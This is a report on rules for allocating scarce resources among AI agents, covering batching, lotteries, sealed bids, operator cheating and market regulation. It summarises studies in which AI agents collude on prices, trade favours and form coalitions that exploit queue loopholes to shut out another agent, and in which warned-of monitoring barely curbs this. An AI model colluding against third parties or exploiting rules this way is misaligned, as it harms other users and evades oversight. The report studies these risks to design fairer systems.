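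The agency had also proposed to ban related companies from registering the same worker, but it postponed the ban. Counting workers instead of employers had already made the ban much less important. An operator that allocates computing time to companies can't solve this problem the same way, because a company can set up subsidiaries and enter through each of them.

### Linking an agent to its principal

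Giving each AI agent an identity doesn't solve this problem. According to Aldridge, the standards that developers published for AI agents in 2024 and 2025 cover tools, payment and identity, but none specifies who gets a scarce resource. If a principal can register a hundred agents, each with a valid identity, a lottery with one entry per agent gives that principal a hundred entries. The operator needs to know whom each agent acts for, for example through a statement signed by the principal that the agent presents with its request.

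A principal may not want to give its name to every operator. Proof of personhood shows that a request comes from a distinct person without revealing which one. In one form, a trusted body checks each person once and issues a credential that contains a secret number. To enter a draw, the person's agent combines the secret number with the name of the draw to produce a code. The same credential always produces the same code for that draw, so the operator can reject a second entry. The code changes with each draw, so operators cannot track the person across draws.

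The weak point is that people can lend or sell their credentials. If one of the four principals borrows nine, it holds 10 of the 13 entries and wins 77% of the time. The clinic can prevent this by giving the slot only to the person whose credential won, but computing time has no door where anyone can check. There, a credential is simply a more expensive entry. Whether principals buy extra ones depends on how much a second entry is worth, which for N principals with one entry each is

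V × (N − 1) / (N × (N + 1))

With a prize of 100, a borrowed credential raises expected winnings by 15 in a draw among four principals, but by only 0.10 in a draw among a thousand. Borrowed credentials are therefore a bigger threat in small draws for valuable prizes than in large draws for a single slot. The issuer also has to avoid giving anyone two credentials, since that person would have two entries in every draw.

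### Learning not to compete

Limiting each principal to one entry does not stop agents of different principals from cooperating at someone else's expense, which economists call collusion. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, but several experiments have found that programs can reach similar results without them.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, which here means the prices that all the firms charged recently. After each round it updates the score of the price it chose:

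new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profits. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs in response, which made undercutting unprofitable, and then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion weakened with more firms but was still substantial with three or four.

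The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years at one auction a day, but about seven months at one a minute, the rate on Arbitrum. A developer could also train a program in simulation first.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, applied the same learning method to simulated traders with private information about an asset. If they all trade cautiously, the price reveals less of what they know and they share a larger profit. In markets with little random trading, the traders learned to punish any trader that stopped being cautious. A large price move set off a period of aggressive trading that cut everyone's profits.

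In noisier markets, the programs stayed cautious because they had learned badly. Suppose an aggressive trade is equally likely to gain 30 or lose 20, while a cautious one always gains 3. The aggressive trade is better on average, but a program that loses 20 at first may switch to the cautious trade and never find this out. If every program makes the same mistake, they all earn more than they would by competing.

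Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. Whether there was an agreement matters for whether anyone broke the law, but other traders lose money either way.

### What language models did

AI agents built on language models can reason about cooperating from the start, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to try it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $100 to a buyer and $80 to a seller, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers had instructions to maximize profit, and in most tests they could message each other. All the agents in the main tests used GPT-4.1.

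| Conditions for sellers | Average price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | 86.18–89.69 |
| Messages | $90.52 | 88.06–92.87 |
| Messages, with a monitor | $86.24 | 85.15–87.30 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | 95.84–96.60 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | 95.65–96.55 |

When sellers could send messages, they planned together more often and asked for higher prices. But buyers paid barely more than the competitive price, and the interval for the price they paid overlaps with the one for sellers without messages, so the evidence that these agents succeeded in coordinating is weaker than the evidence that they tried.

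Pressure from the CEO had a much larger effect, and a warning that regulators were monitoring the messages did almost nothing to reduce it. However, the CEO had told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if margins were poor, so a seller might hold out for a high price without any help from the others. Sellers' total profit was no higher under pressure, which also suggests that they were following the instruction more than running a successful cartel.

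This market matched bids and offers only at the end of each round, so speed did not matter. Batching requests would therefore not prevent such behaviour. Newer models may behave differently.

### Which auctions are easier to rig

A second-price auction makes an agreement between bidders easy to keep. The clinic's four principals value the slot at 100, 80, 60 and 40. If they agree that the first should win, its agent bids 100 and the others bid nothing, so the first principal pays nothing instead of 80. To break the agreement and win the slot, the second agent would have to bid more than 100, and it would then pay 100 for a slot its principal values at 80.

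In a first-price auction, the first agent has to bid low to benefit from the agreement. If it bids 1, the second agent can bid 2 and gain 78, so an agreement about a single auction would probably fail.

Repetition makes agreements possible in first-price auctions too. Suppose the clinic auctions a slot every day, each slot is worth 100 to all four principals, and the agents take turns winning at a price of 1. Each principal gains about 25 a day on average. An agent that bids 2 out of turn gains 98 once, but it loses more than that if the others then compete fully for at least four days. The agents have to notice the cheating, which is easy if the clinic publishes every bid and harder if it announces only that the slot has been sold.

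Agreements to keep bids low are also easier when there are few bidders or when rivals depend on the same intermediary, as Arbitrum's two main bidders did when they began using one reseller. A draw with one entry per principal is less vulnerable to such agreements because it has no price to hold down.

These comparisons assume that bidders understand what they would gain from an agreement. Programs that learn by trial and error may behave differently, and could even do worse in first-price auctions. Calvano and colleagues, Dou and colleagues, and Agrawal and colleagues each studied one kind of market, so their results don't show which auction format would be safest for AI agents.

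### Agents that share a model

Agents built on the same model may make the same choice without trying to cooperate. The crowding experiments showed this directly, with most models sending nearly every job to one server. Evidence on collusion is less clear. Dou and colleagues gave all their traders identical learning programs, which they consider helpful but not essential to collusion. They suggest that firms relying on similar AI models could end up coordinating through them, much as shops do when they buy pricing software from one supplier, but their simulations did not use such models.

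Mixing models does not reliably solve the problem. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, sellers got an average price of $91.44 when they all used GPT-4.1, $88.63 when they all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 when the group was mixed. The mixed group made the highest average profit, but the intervals for both prices and profits overlap.

How similar agents would behave under batching, sealed bids or lotteries is mostly conjecture. If they all respond as soon as a window opens, batching treats them equally, but the operator needs enough capacity for the surge. Their bids could also share an error. If four agents estimate that a prize worth 100 is worth 115 and all bid that amount, the winner pays 115 and loses 15, and comparing the bids would not have revealed the mistake.

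Similar agents could waste slots if the operator holds several draws. Suppose the clinic holds one draw for a Monday slot and another for a Tuesday slot, and each agent may enter only one. If all four choose Monday, Tuesday's slot goes unused. If each chose at random, both slots would be filled 87.5% of the time. The clinic can avoid the problem by asking each agent to list every day its principal could attend, then going through the agents in random order and giving each the best slot left.

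In a commit-and-reveal scheme, a random number protects each sealed bid. If an agent lets its language model make up that number, another copy of the model might come up with the same one, so the agent should use a proper random-number generator instead.

### An operator that cheats

An operator that draws lots on its own computer can repeat the draw until the agent it favours wins. With four entries, that agent has a 94% chance of winning at least one of ten draws. The clinic can prevent this by using public randomness. It publishes a list of entries, numbered 0 to 3, and says it will use a figure from that evening's national lottery. If the figure is 27, dividing by four leaves a remainder of 3, so entry 3 wins. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the list can show codes instead of patients' names.

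The entries have to close before anyone knows the random number. *Quick Order Fairness* (2023) describes how the XRP Ledger blockchain once ordered transactions by their identification codes. An attacker could keep generating new versions of a transaction until one had a code low enough to go first. The developers fixed this by shuffling the order with a random value that depends on all the accepted transactions.

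*EIP-7956* (Aryaethn, 2025), a draft proposal for Ethereum, would sort the transactions in each block by combining each one's code with a fresh random number, so that whoever assembles the block could not choose the order. But if they can still add transactions after learning the number, they can try new versions of a transaction until one sorts first. With 99 other transactions, this takes about 100 attempts, which a computer can make in a fraction of a second.

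A fair order also doesn't help an agent whose request the operator leaves out. Notes by Ethereum's developers describe an extreme case, a block that contains only a target trade and the transaction of someone who paid to be next to it. Aldridge argues that although blockchains process transactions in batches, whoever assembles a batch controls it, which brings back the front running that batch auctions were meant to remove. An operator can give each agent a signed receipt for its request, so that an agent left off the published list has evidence of cheating.

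Threshold encryption keeps any single organization from reading bids early, but the organizations that share the key could still secretly open the bids together, possibly without leaving a trace. Encryption can also encourage duplicate entries. Wang and colleagues expect hiding pending transactions to increase speculative ones, because traders who cannot see an opportunity coming send requests blindly.

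Operators that run their own agents have the strongest reason to cheat. Suppose the clinic's own booking agent has a customer who values the slot at 85, and the clinic keeps whatever that customer gains. If outside agents bid 100 and 80, an honest sale would earn the clinic 80. If the clinic bids 101, it pays itself and keeps a slot worth 85, although someone else values it at 100. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the clinic can bid high without seeing the other bids. A rule that bars operators from bidding in their own auctions would prevent it, if an outsider can check who is behind each bid.

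An auditor can also look for patterns in the results. If an agent should win a quarter of draws but wins 40 out of 100, the probability of it winning that many by chance is less than one in a thousand. Four wins out of ten would be weak evidence of cheating, since fair draws would produce at least that many about 22% of the time. For auctions, the auditor needs to see all the bids, but publishing them would help agents that want to punish rivals for competing. The operator can reduce that risk by showing the bids only to the auditor or publishing them after a long delay.

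## Have these rules been tested with AI agents?

No published experiment appears to have tested the same language-model agents on the same task under first come, first served and under batching, random ordering or sealed bids. HFTBench and Magentic Marketplace showed that answering sooner can give an agent an advantage, but neither changed the rule to see whether agents would stop hurrying. The closest comparison of two rules is more than ten years old and used simple trading programs. Newer experiments with language models either test a single rule or compare rules in settings where speed makes no difference.

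### Fast and slow trading programs

Wah and Wellman first simulated an asset that traded on two markets, where one infinitely fast trader profited from price differences between them. They found that this trader could make the market as a whole worse off and recommended periodic auctions. Wah, Hurd and Wellman (2015), in *Strategic Market Choice*, then asked whether traders would choose such auctions if they could use a continuous market instead.

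The simulation had 21 fast programs and 21 slow ones, and each stayed in one market for the whole run. The fast programs visited their market every 250 time steps on average and the slow ones every 500. On each visit, a program saw the asset's current value and replaced its old order with a new one to buy or sell a single unit. That order could go out of date before the next visit. The batch market held an auction every 100 steps.

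The programs followed fixed strategies, such as asking for a random profit margin within a set range. Wah and colleagues ran thousands of simulations with different mixtures of 12 strategies, looking for mixtures in which no program would gain by switching strategies. In every such mixture they found, all 42 programs were in the same market. In some it was the continuous market and in others the batch market, so the two can be compared.

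| Other traders present | Market | Gains of fast programs | Gains of slow programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Continuous | 15,355 | 5,887 | 21,242 |
| Few | Batch | 14,697 | 6,353 | 21,050 |
| More | Continuous | 14,483 | 5,251 | 19,734 |
| More | Batch | 13,850 | 6,367 | 20,217 |

*Gains are in the simulation's own units. The last row averages two mixtures.*

Slow programs earned 8% more in the batch market when there were few other traders and 21% more when there were more traders. Fast programs earned about 4% less in both cases. The total changed by only 1% to 2%, so batching mainly moved gains from fast programs to slow ones. When the asset's value returned quickly to its usual level, old orders were less risky to leave in the market, and slow programs gained only about 2% from batching.

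A slow program usually did best in the market where the other slow programs were. If those were evenly split, its best choice depended on the fast programs. With few other traders present, the batch market was always its best choice when all the fast programs were in the continuous market, but only 31% of the time when they were all in the batch market. The fast programs did best in whichever market the slow ones were in. When both markets had many other traders, the only stable result Wah and colleagues found had everyone in the batch market.

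The fast programs had a reason to follow because batching did not remove all of their advantage. Batching only cancels leads that are short compared with the time between auctions, and a slow program left its order in place for 500 steps on average, or about five auctions, unless it traded sooner. A fast program could therefore still trade against orders based on old information.

None of the programs could pay to become faster, time an order to arrive just before an auction, or change markets during a run. The simulation therefore shows who benefits from batching when speeds are fixed, but not whether batching would reduce spending on speed.

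### Bidding for a shared machine

Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, tested language-model agents on tasks closer to real work. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation. They had 25 minutes for each task and did up to four tasks in a row. The agents could run code only on one shared machine, which they used one at a time for up to five minutes per turn.

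To get a turn, an agent states which place in the order it wants, how long it needs and how much it will pay from a budget of 1,000 credits. The other agents can see its bid but not its remaining budget or time. The agents then explain their requests, can send each other private messages, and vote on the full order. Every agent that gets a place pays its own bid when its turn begins, even if it is last.

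Agents had instructions to rank each other mainly by bid and to ignore time already spent in the queue. Each agent's clock also stopped during the negotiation, so replying quickly gave no advantage. Time spent waiting for a turn did count against the deadline, which gave agents a reason to want an early place.

The agents added rules of their own to the bidding. Some gave up a place in return for a later favour, and some pairs agreed to take turns at the front. The newer, larger models did this far more often than the smaller ones.

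| Model | Short jobs first | Returning favours | Forming coalitions | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 19% | 14% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 13% | 10% | 22% |
| GLM-5.3 | 26% | 18% | 27% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

*Share of negotiation rounds in the first task that showed each behaviour, as classified by language models.*

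The last column seems to show agents bringing back first come, first served against their instructions, but it may include agents that rejected that rule. One of the published examples of this behaviour is an agent arguing that order of arrival should not count.

Kumar and colleagues describe the arrangements as spontaneous, and nobody told the agents to form alliances. But the instructions encouraged them to study what had persuaded others in earlier rounds, and separate instructions for summarizing old rounds called for keeping promises and tie-breaking rules in the summaries. Both sets of instructions made it easier for an arrangement to last. Without memory of earlier rounds, GLM-5.3 formed no coalitions and returned no favours.

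Cooperation weakened and bids rose as runs went on. The median winning bid went from 350 to 625 credits with GLM-5.3, and from 300 to 875 with Kimi K3. Unspent credits expired at the end of each task, so agents had little reason to save them. The bids are therefore a poor guide to what principals would pay in real money.

In another test, one agent started with 1,500 credits and the others with 1,000. When the richer agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and still had most of its budget, it bid 1,136 on average, more than any rival's entire budget, and came first in 84% of rounds. When it ran on GLM-5.3, it spent heavily at the start, and its share of first places fell from 45% to 11% as its credits ran out.

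No model finished its first task within the deadline. The best model on the public leaderboard fully solves only 4.5% of these tasks, even without having to share a machine. Kumar and colleagues say they have not established whether the agents' arrangements helped or hurt the group, and they leave a comparison with a central scheduler to future work.

*SCARCE* also gave agents unusual control by letting their votes decide the order. An operator could instead collect sealed bids and rank them itself, without a vote. The agents could still agree privately on what to bid, so the alliances are a reason to worry about sealed-bid auctions too, although this experiment did not test one.

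### Trading favours in a queue

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents in a queue that was first come, first served unless one agent did another a favour. Agents A, B and C waited in that order for a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage, and went to the back of the queue after the first stage.

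The first 20 hours cost $30 each and the next 24 cost $150 each. Every agent starts with $180, just enough for six cheap hours, and receives $500 for finishing its first stage. Four expensive hours cost $600, so an agent can finish only if it completes both stages during the cheap period.

An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. This was free in one condition and cost $80 in the other. No agent could move itself forward, so the $80 was a fee for helping another agent rather than a bid for priority.

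A moved C to the front in four of six trials and never moved B there, since B was already next. C moved A forward in four trials and B in two. A said in some trials that it wanted to gain an ally, and in others that the move would unsettle its competitors without disadvantaging itself.

When favours were free, A and C tended to alternate until both had finished, which left B with nothing. Huang and colleagues call this monopolization and report that it happened less often when a favour cost $80. At that price, A had no reason to pay for a second favour once its job was done. Six trials are too few to estimate how common such alliances are, since finding them in four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 22% to 96%.

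The fee made monopolization rarer, but it also reduced the number of jobs finished. Both conditions allowed favours, but the rules are enough to work out what would happen without them.

| Rule | Order of stages | Cheap hours used | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No favours | A, B, C | 18 | 0 |
| Free favours | A, C, A, C | 20 | 2 |
| Favours cost $80 | A, C, A | 16 | 1 |

*The first row follows from the rules. The others are the typical patterns in the trials.*

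Without favours, all three agents complete their first stage in 18 hours. The remaining two cheap hours are too few for anyone's second stage, so no agent finishes its job. The alliance that shut out B also completed two jobs, the most that 20 cheap hours allow. A test that counted only how often an agent is shut out would rank the plain queue first, even though no jobs are finished under it.

Speed had no effect in this experiment because the starting order was fixed. The results are therefore better evidence that language-model agents will use a loophole in a queue than of how they behave in a race.

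### Comparisons that leave out speed

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) comes closest to giving language-model agents the same task under different rules. Four buyers and four sellers trade under five sets of rules. One is a sealed-bid market that matches all orders together, and another is a continuous market where each agent can accept an offer, post one or pass. The contrast between these two resembles the choice between batching and continuous trading, but agents in the continuous market act in random order, so they gain nothing by responding faster.

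Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared free negotiation with central rules for pairing participants, such as workers with employers. The central rules generally produced better and more stable matches. Under two of them, the agents reported their true preferences much more often than people did in similar experiments.

That is encouraging for second-price auctions, which also depend on honest reports. But the agents did not always respond to incentives as theory predicts. One rule under which lying never helps an agent did not always produce more honesty than another under which lying sometimes can help.

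Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents bid for shares of a divisible resource, such as computing capacity. An agent whose bid is a quarter of the total gets a quarter of the resource. The formula is the same as in the contest for the clinic's slot, except that the bid determines an agent's share of the resource instead of its chance of getting all of it. Because all the agents bid at the same time, a faster agent has no advantage.

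*LADS* (2026) compares order of arrival with another rule. Web agents often wait for results from tools, such as a requested page, and several agents may receive these results over one connection. Choosing the delivery order more carefully, instead of sending the oldest result first, cut the average time to complete a job by 44.6% in a controlled test and 42.4% in one based on web data. The agents could not respond by paying for speed or sending extra requests, so order of arrival can be inefficient even without a race.

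### An experiment that would answer the question

The clinic could serve as the test. In each round it releases one slot, worth 100 points to each of four principals, and their agents can keep points or spend them on speed. The experimenter runs the same agents under four rules and changes only the rule and its description. If the agents behave as the contest model predicts, the results should be close to these:

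| Rule | Spent on speed | Paid to the clinic | Left for the principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| First come, first served with random delays | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| Batch and draw, one entry each | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Batch and sealed second-price bids | 0 | 100 | 0 |

*The second row assumes that random delays lower the exponent r from 1 to 0.2.*

The agents also need ways to trade quality for speed, such as switching to a smaller model or skipping a check of the principal's calendar. If the slot clashes with the calendar in a fifth of rounds, the experimenter can measure decision quality by how often the winner's principal can attend. A simulated clock should add a fixed delay for each word an agent generates, so that the results don't depend on how busy the model provider's servers are.

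The experimenter can see who wins by giving the principals different values for the slot and letting some agents buy speed more cheaply. The clinic can measure duplicate entries by running the draw once with a limit of one entry per principal and once without. If there is no limit and each entry carries a charge, the model predicts as much spending on entries as on speed.

Collusion takes longer to appear, so each session needs many rounds. Comparing agents that remember earlier rounds with agents that don't would show whether low bids come from cooperation or from poor bidding. *SCARCE* suggests testing private messages separately, since its agents arranged many of their deals through them.

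The wording of the instructions could affect the results as much as the rule does. In the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9% of deadlines when a status report wrongly showed a server as unavailable. Adding 69 words about how the server might recover cut the miss rate to 6.8%, while a reminder of similar length about the existing rules cut it only to 51.6%.

Huang and colleagues also tested three sellers that could message each other, and gave the sellers three versions of their instructions. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with the basic version, in none with advice to value long-term returns, and in three when the sellers also had a patient, reward-seeking personality. Experimenters should therefore describe each access rule in several ways and check that the results hold for every wording.

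Agrawal and colleagues found that the bids in the first round can influence a whole session, so rounds in the same session can't be counted as independent results. If the winner's principal could attend 80% of the time under one rule and 90% under another, an experimenter taking one result from each session would need about 200 sessions per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

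The rules can then be compared by their total benefit:

total benefit = value of slots used − spending on speed − spending on extra entries

Bids paid to the clinic stay in the total, but the experimenter should also report what the principals keep. If batching cuts spending on speed by 60 points but agents spend 60 more on extra entries, the total does not change. Running the same rounds with simple scripted programs would show whether language-model agents respond to the rules differently from the programs that exchanges already deal with.

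## Who would have to adopt these rules, and why might they not?

Only the operator of a shared resource can replace its first-come, first-served rule. Some operators might not do so because they earn money from the race, and others because they don't pay for the waste it causes.

### Income from selling speed

Stock exchanges earn very little from trading itself. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) estimates that in 2015 the three main US exchange groups charged an average of $0.0001 per share to each side of a trade, so buying 100 shares cost one cent. The same groups earned $675 million to $790 million that year by selling speed, mainly fast data feeds and space for trading firms' servers next to their own. At 10% annual growth, which the paper treats as conservative, this revenue would have reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022. Nasdaq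 once sold four levels of server connection. The most expensive was about 2 microseconds faster than the cheapest and cost about ten times as much.

A share is the same wherever it trades, and US rules make it easy to compare prices across exchanges, so an exchange that raises its trading fee loses business to its rivals. But a fast connection to Nasdaq helps only with trades on Nasdaq, so no other exchange can offer a cheaper substitute.

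Trading firms still have some bargaining power, because they can post their prices on another exchange and investors' orders will follow. In the model, M exchanges and N equally fast firms divide sniping prizes worth V a year. By selling speed, the exchanges together collect less than

V × M / ((M − 1) × (N − 1))

With three exchanges and six firms, that is less than 30% of the prizes, and the firms keep the rest.

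### The risk of being copied

Suppose the prizes are worth 100 a year and each of the three exchanges earns 9 from selling speed. If one exchange switches to frequent batch auctions, firms that post prices there no longer lose money to snipers, so they can offer investors better prices. In the model, all trading moves to that exchange, even if its fee takes most of the saving. Its rivals earn nothing until they copy the design. Competition then pushes trading fees back to zero, and no exchange can still earn money from speed.

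| Exchanges that use batch auctions | Each batch exchange earns | Each continuous exchange earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 |
| One | 83 to 100 | 0 |
| Two or more | 0 | 0 |

*Yearly profits with three exchanges, six fast firms and prizes worth 100.*

Each of the three exchanges would gain from being the only one to switch, but all three would lose if they all switched. Trading firms face a similar prisoner's dilemma when they buy speed. The race would end if the firms all stopped buying speed, whereas the exchanges keep it going if they all refrain from switching.

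An exchange's decision therefore depends on how soon it expects rivals to copy it. At an interest rate of 5%, losing 9 a year in speed income forever is equivalent to losing 180 today. A profit of 83 a year while the exchange leads its rivals is worth about 155 today if the lead lasts two years and 227 if it lasts three, so the exchange needs a lead of more than two years. An exchange that earns 2 a year from speed would give up 40, which a one-year lead would more than cover. A new exchange has no speed income to lose, but starting one is expensive. IEX raised an estimated $100 million or more before it won approval as an exchange.

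The most thorough attempt at reform did come from a small exchange. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed an order delay that exempted cancellations, similar to the one Baldauf and Mollner recommend. Larger exchanges opposed it, and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange later bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. This fits the theory, but one case is weak evidence.

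The model probably also overstates how quickly traders would move. In the model, every investor's order goes to the exchange with the best price after fees, but real brokers have their own interests. A batch exchange might attract only some of the trading, which would make switching less profitable.

Investors could in principle pay for a batch exchange themselves. But the race costs them only about 0.005% of what they trade, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase, so few have reason to organize. The exchanges and trading firms that share the profits from the race stand to lose far more if it ends.

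### What a regulator could change

A regulator could require every exchange to use batch auctions. Budish and colleagues think a smaller intervention might be enough. For example, the regulator could temporarily stop rivals from copying a new design, as the US drug regulator does for some medicines that companies cannot patent. Their rough calculation suggests that one to two years of protection could persuade a newcomer to enter the market.

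The regulator could also make entry cheaper or less risky. A newcomer has reason to enter if

cost of applying / chance of approval < value of profits before rivals copy

Suppose an application costs 50 and has an even chance of approval. The cost divided by the chance of approval is 100, more than the roughly 79 that one year's profit of 83 is worth today, so entry would not pay. If the regulator made clear in advance which designs it would welcome, and this raised the chance of approval to 90%, the figure would fall from 100 to about 56 and entry would pay.

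In 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) invited new designs for trading rarely traded shares. It named batch auctions as one possibility and signalled that it might let an exchange with such a design be the only one to trade a given share.

Another SEC proposal could make entry harder. Rule 611 bars exchanges from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. According to National Law Review's *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule* (2026), this helps a start-up exchange because other traders have to respect its prices and connect to it, which also brings it income from data and connections. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule, and a senior SEC official expects this to happen in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, 2026).

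The proposal matters here because Budish and colleagues assume that exchanges are easy to compare when they predict that a batch exchange would win business. Skadden's *A New Era for Equity Market Structure* (2026) warns that smaller exchanges could face more competitive pressure without the trade-through rule. Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* points out that brokers would still have a duty to seek the best terms for their customers, so a batch exchange with better prices could still attract orders. It might grow more slowly, but rivals that copied it might also take longer to win its customers away.

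### Operators that sell priority

An operator that switches to auctioning priority earns money from the change. Arbitrum's auction raised about $7.1 million in its first year, while a free draw would have raised nothing. That income also gives the operator a reason to keep speed valuable. Switching to batching would make a head start worth much less, so bids would fall. The operator can also raise bids by making everyone else wait longer, even if a shorter delay already prevents most of the waste.

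US stock exchanges would struggle to sell one firm an exclusive head start. The law requires their fees to be reasonable and not to discriminate unfairly, so Budish and colleagues assume that an exchange has to sell speed to at least two firms or to none.

A clinic would lose nothing by ending a race among patients' agents to book appointments, because it earns nothing from their speed. But the patients pay for the agents, so the clinic may not notice the waste until requests overload its website or appointments go unused. An organization that runs agents on its own computers pays for all the computing the race uses, which gives it the strongest reason to adopt the rules.

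### What agent standards leave out

Aldridge describes three shared standards that developers have published to let AI agents work with many different services. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, lets an agent find and use outside tools and data. x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets an agent pay for things. ERC-8004, a draft from August 2025, gives each agent a public identity and a record of feedback from its customers. As of her September 2026 survey, none of the three determined who gets a scarce resource.

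An x402 payment has no step for choosing between buyers. An agent requests an item from a server, and the server replies with a price. The agent repeats its request with a signed payment attached, and the server delivers the item once a payment service has checked and settled the payment. If four agents request a clinic's last appointment, all four can receive the same price and send payment. A server that handles paid requests as they arrive will give the appointment to the fastest agent. The clinic could avoid this by holding a draw first and quoting a price only to the winner.

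In Aldridge's own method, each agent reports how much its principal cares about a few features, such as price or battery life, and the method uses these reports to match agents with products. In 100 simulated markets, 16% of agents got a product that was worse for them than the average one, compared with 50% under random assignment. But on her main measure, which combines fairness and total benefit, the method did no better than letting agents take turns choosing.

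Her results also show a limit of any method without payments. If every agent ranks the products in the same order, some agent has to get the worst one. Before matching, her program tests whether every agent could do better than average, and only 22 of the 100 markets passed. Agents that share a model might rank products the same way even more often.

### Faster and faster negotiation

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect personal AI assistants to negotiate with each other at ever higher speeds as each tries to get its user the best deal. They call this high-frequency negotiation and think it could become as important as high-frequency trading. People with more capable assistants and more computing power could get better deals. But Tomašev and colleagues don't regard all the extra computing as waste, because some of it could help agents work out what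 each person wants and reach an agreement.

In one example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One pays the other to withdraw, and the one that withdraws can spend the payment on a request that matters more to its user. This would give the booking to whoever wants it more, but it would also give agents a reason to request rooms their users don't want, in order to be paid to withdraw.

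For shared resources such as computing power, Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions in which every user starts with the same amount of a virtual currency, so a wealthy user could not outbid a poorer one simply by having more money. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed that a fair division should pass an "envy test", meaning that nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. Suppose two patients each have 100 credits. One buys this afternoon's appointment for 60, and the other buys next week's for 20. The result passes if the first patient prefers this afternoon's appointment with 40 credits left, and the second prefers next week's with 80 left.

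Equal budgets leave other advantages in place. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more skilfully, and that people without agents need some other protection. The operator still has to seal the bids, or speed will matter again. Credits discourage high bids only if agents can save them, which the agents in *SCARCE* could not do.

*Virtual Agent Economies* does not test these ideas but calls for supervised pilot projects, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

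### Market rules and alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that alignment depends partly on the rules of the markets where agents trade. Agents may learn whatever those rules reward, including speed, delay or manipulation, so improving each agent separately may not be enough. The race for the clinic's slot supports this argument, because an agent that races is doing what its principal wants, and making it more faithful would not stop the race.

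Inverso and colleagues want designers to write market rules as precise mathematical models, so that designers can prove some properties of a market before it opens. For example, they could prove that the market never leaves a buyer offering £10.05 and a seller asking £10.00 both unmatched. Simulations can't prove this because they try only some of the possible sequences of orders.

Sniping and speed races are harder to rule out by proof because they depend on how traders respond to the rules. Inverso and colleagues recognize this difference in their position paper, which contains no new proof or experiment. They also accept that batching may make price changes less continuous.

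A 1993 study by Gode and Sunder is the best evidence cited that rules can matter more than traders' skill. According to Aldridge's summary, programs that bid at random, but never at a loss, captured almost as much of the possible gains from trade as people did. Aldridge adds that the result depends on traders making independent mistakes, whereas agents that share a model may all make the same mistake.

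### Matching a rule to the setting

The best rule depends on who controls the resource and what agents can reasonably tolerate.

| Setting | Who can impose the rule | How long agents can wait | Can money decide? | How to identify principals | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing cluster | Its owner | Until a machine is free | Yes, or credits | User accounts | Sealed bids |
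| Booking site for a public service | The office or clinic | Minutes to a day | Usually not | Name check on arrival | Batch and draw, urgent cases first |
| Marketplace for services | The marketplace or the customer's agent | Seconds to minutes | Yes, along with quality | Business registration | Batch, shuffle and compare offers |
| Trading venue | The exchange or its regulator | Milliseconds | Yes | Members' accounts | Frequent batch auction |

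These rules are easiest to adopt on **a shared computing cluster**, because the owner controls the scheduling software, knows which account sent each job, and pays for the computing time that duplicate requests waste. The owner can also collect sealed bids for a machine before the previous job finishes. Agents should not be able to reorder the queue, because the agents in two experiments used that power to trade favours.

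The owner of several identical machines can charge every winner the highest losing bid. Suppose three machines are free and the bids are 90, 70, 50, 40 and 10. The top three win and pay 40 each. This works well if every bid comes from a different project. But if one project made the bids of 90 and 50, it pays 80 for two machines worth 140 to it and gains 60. If it withdraws the lower bid, the price falls to 10 and it gains 80 from one machine. The machine it gave up then goes to a job worth 40 instead of one worth 50.

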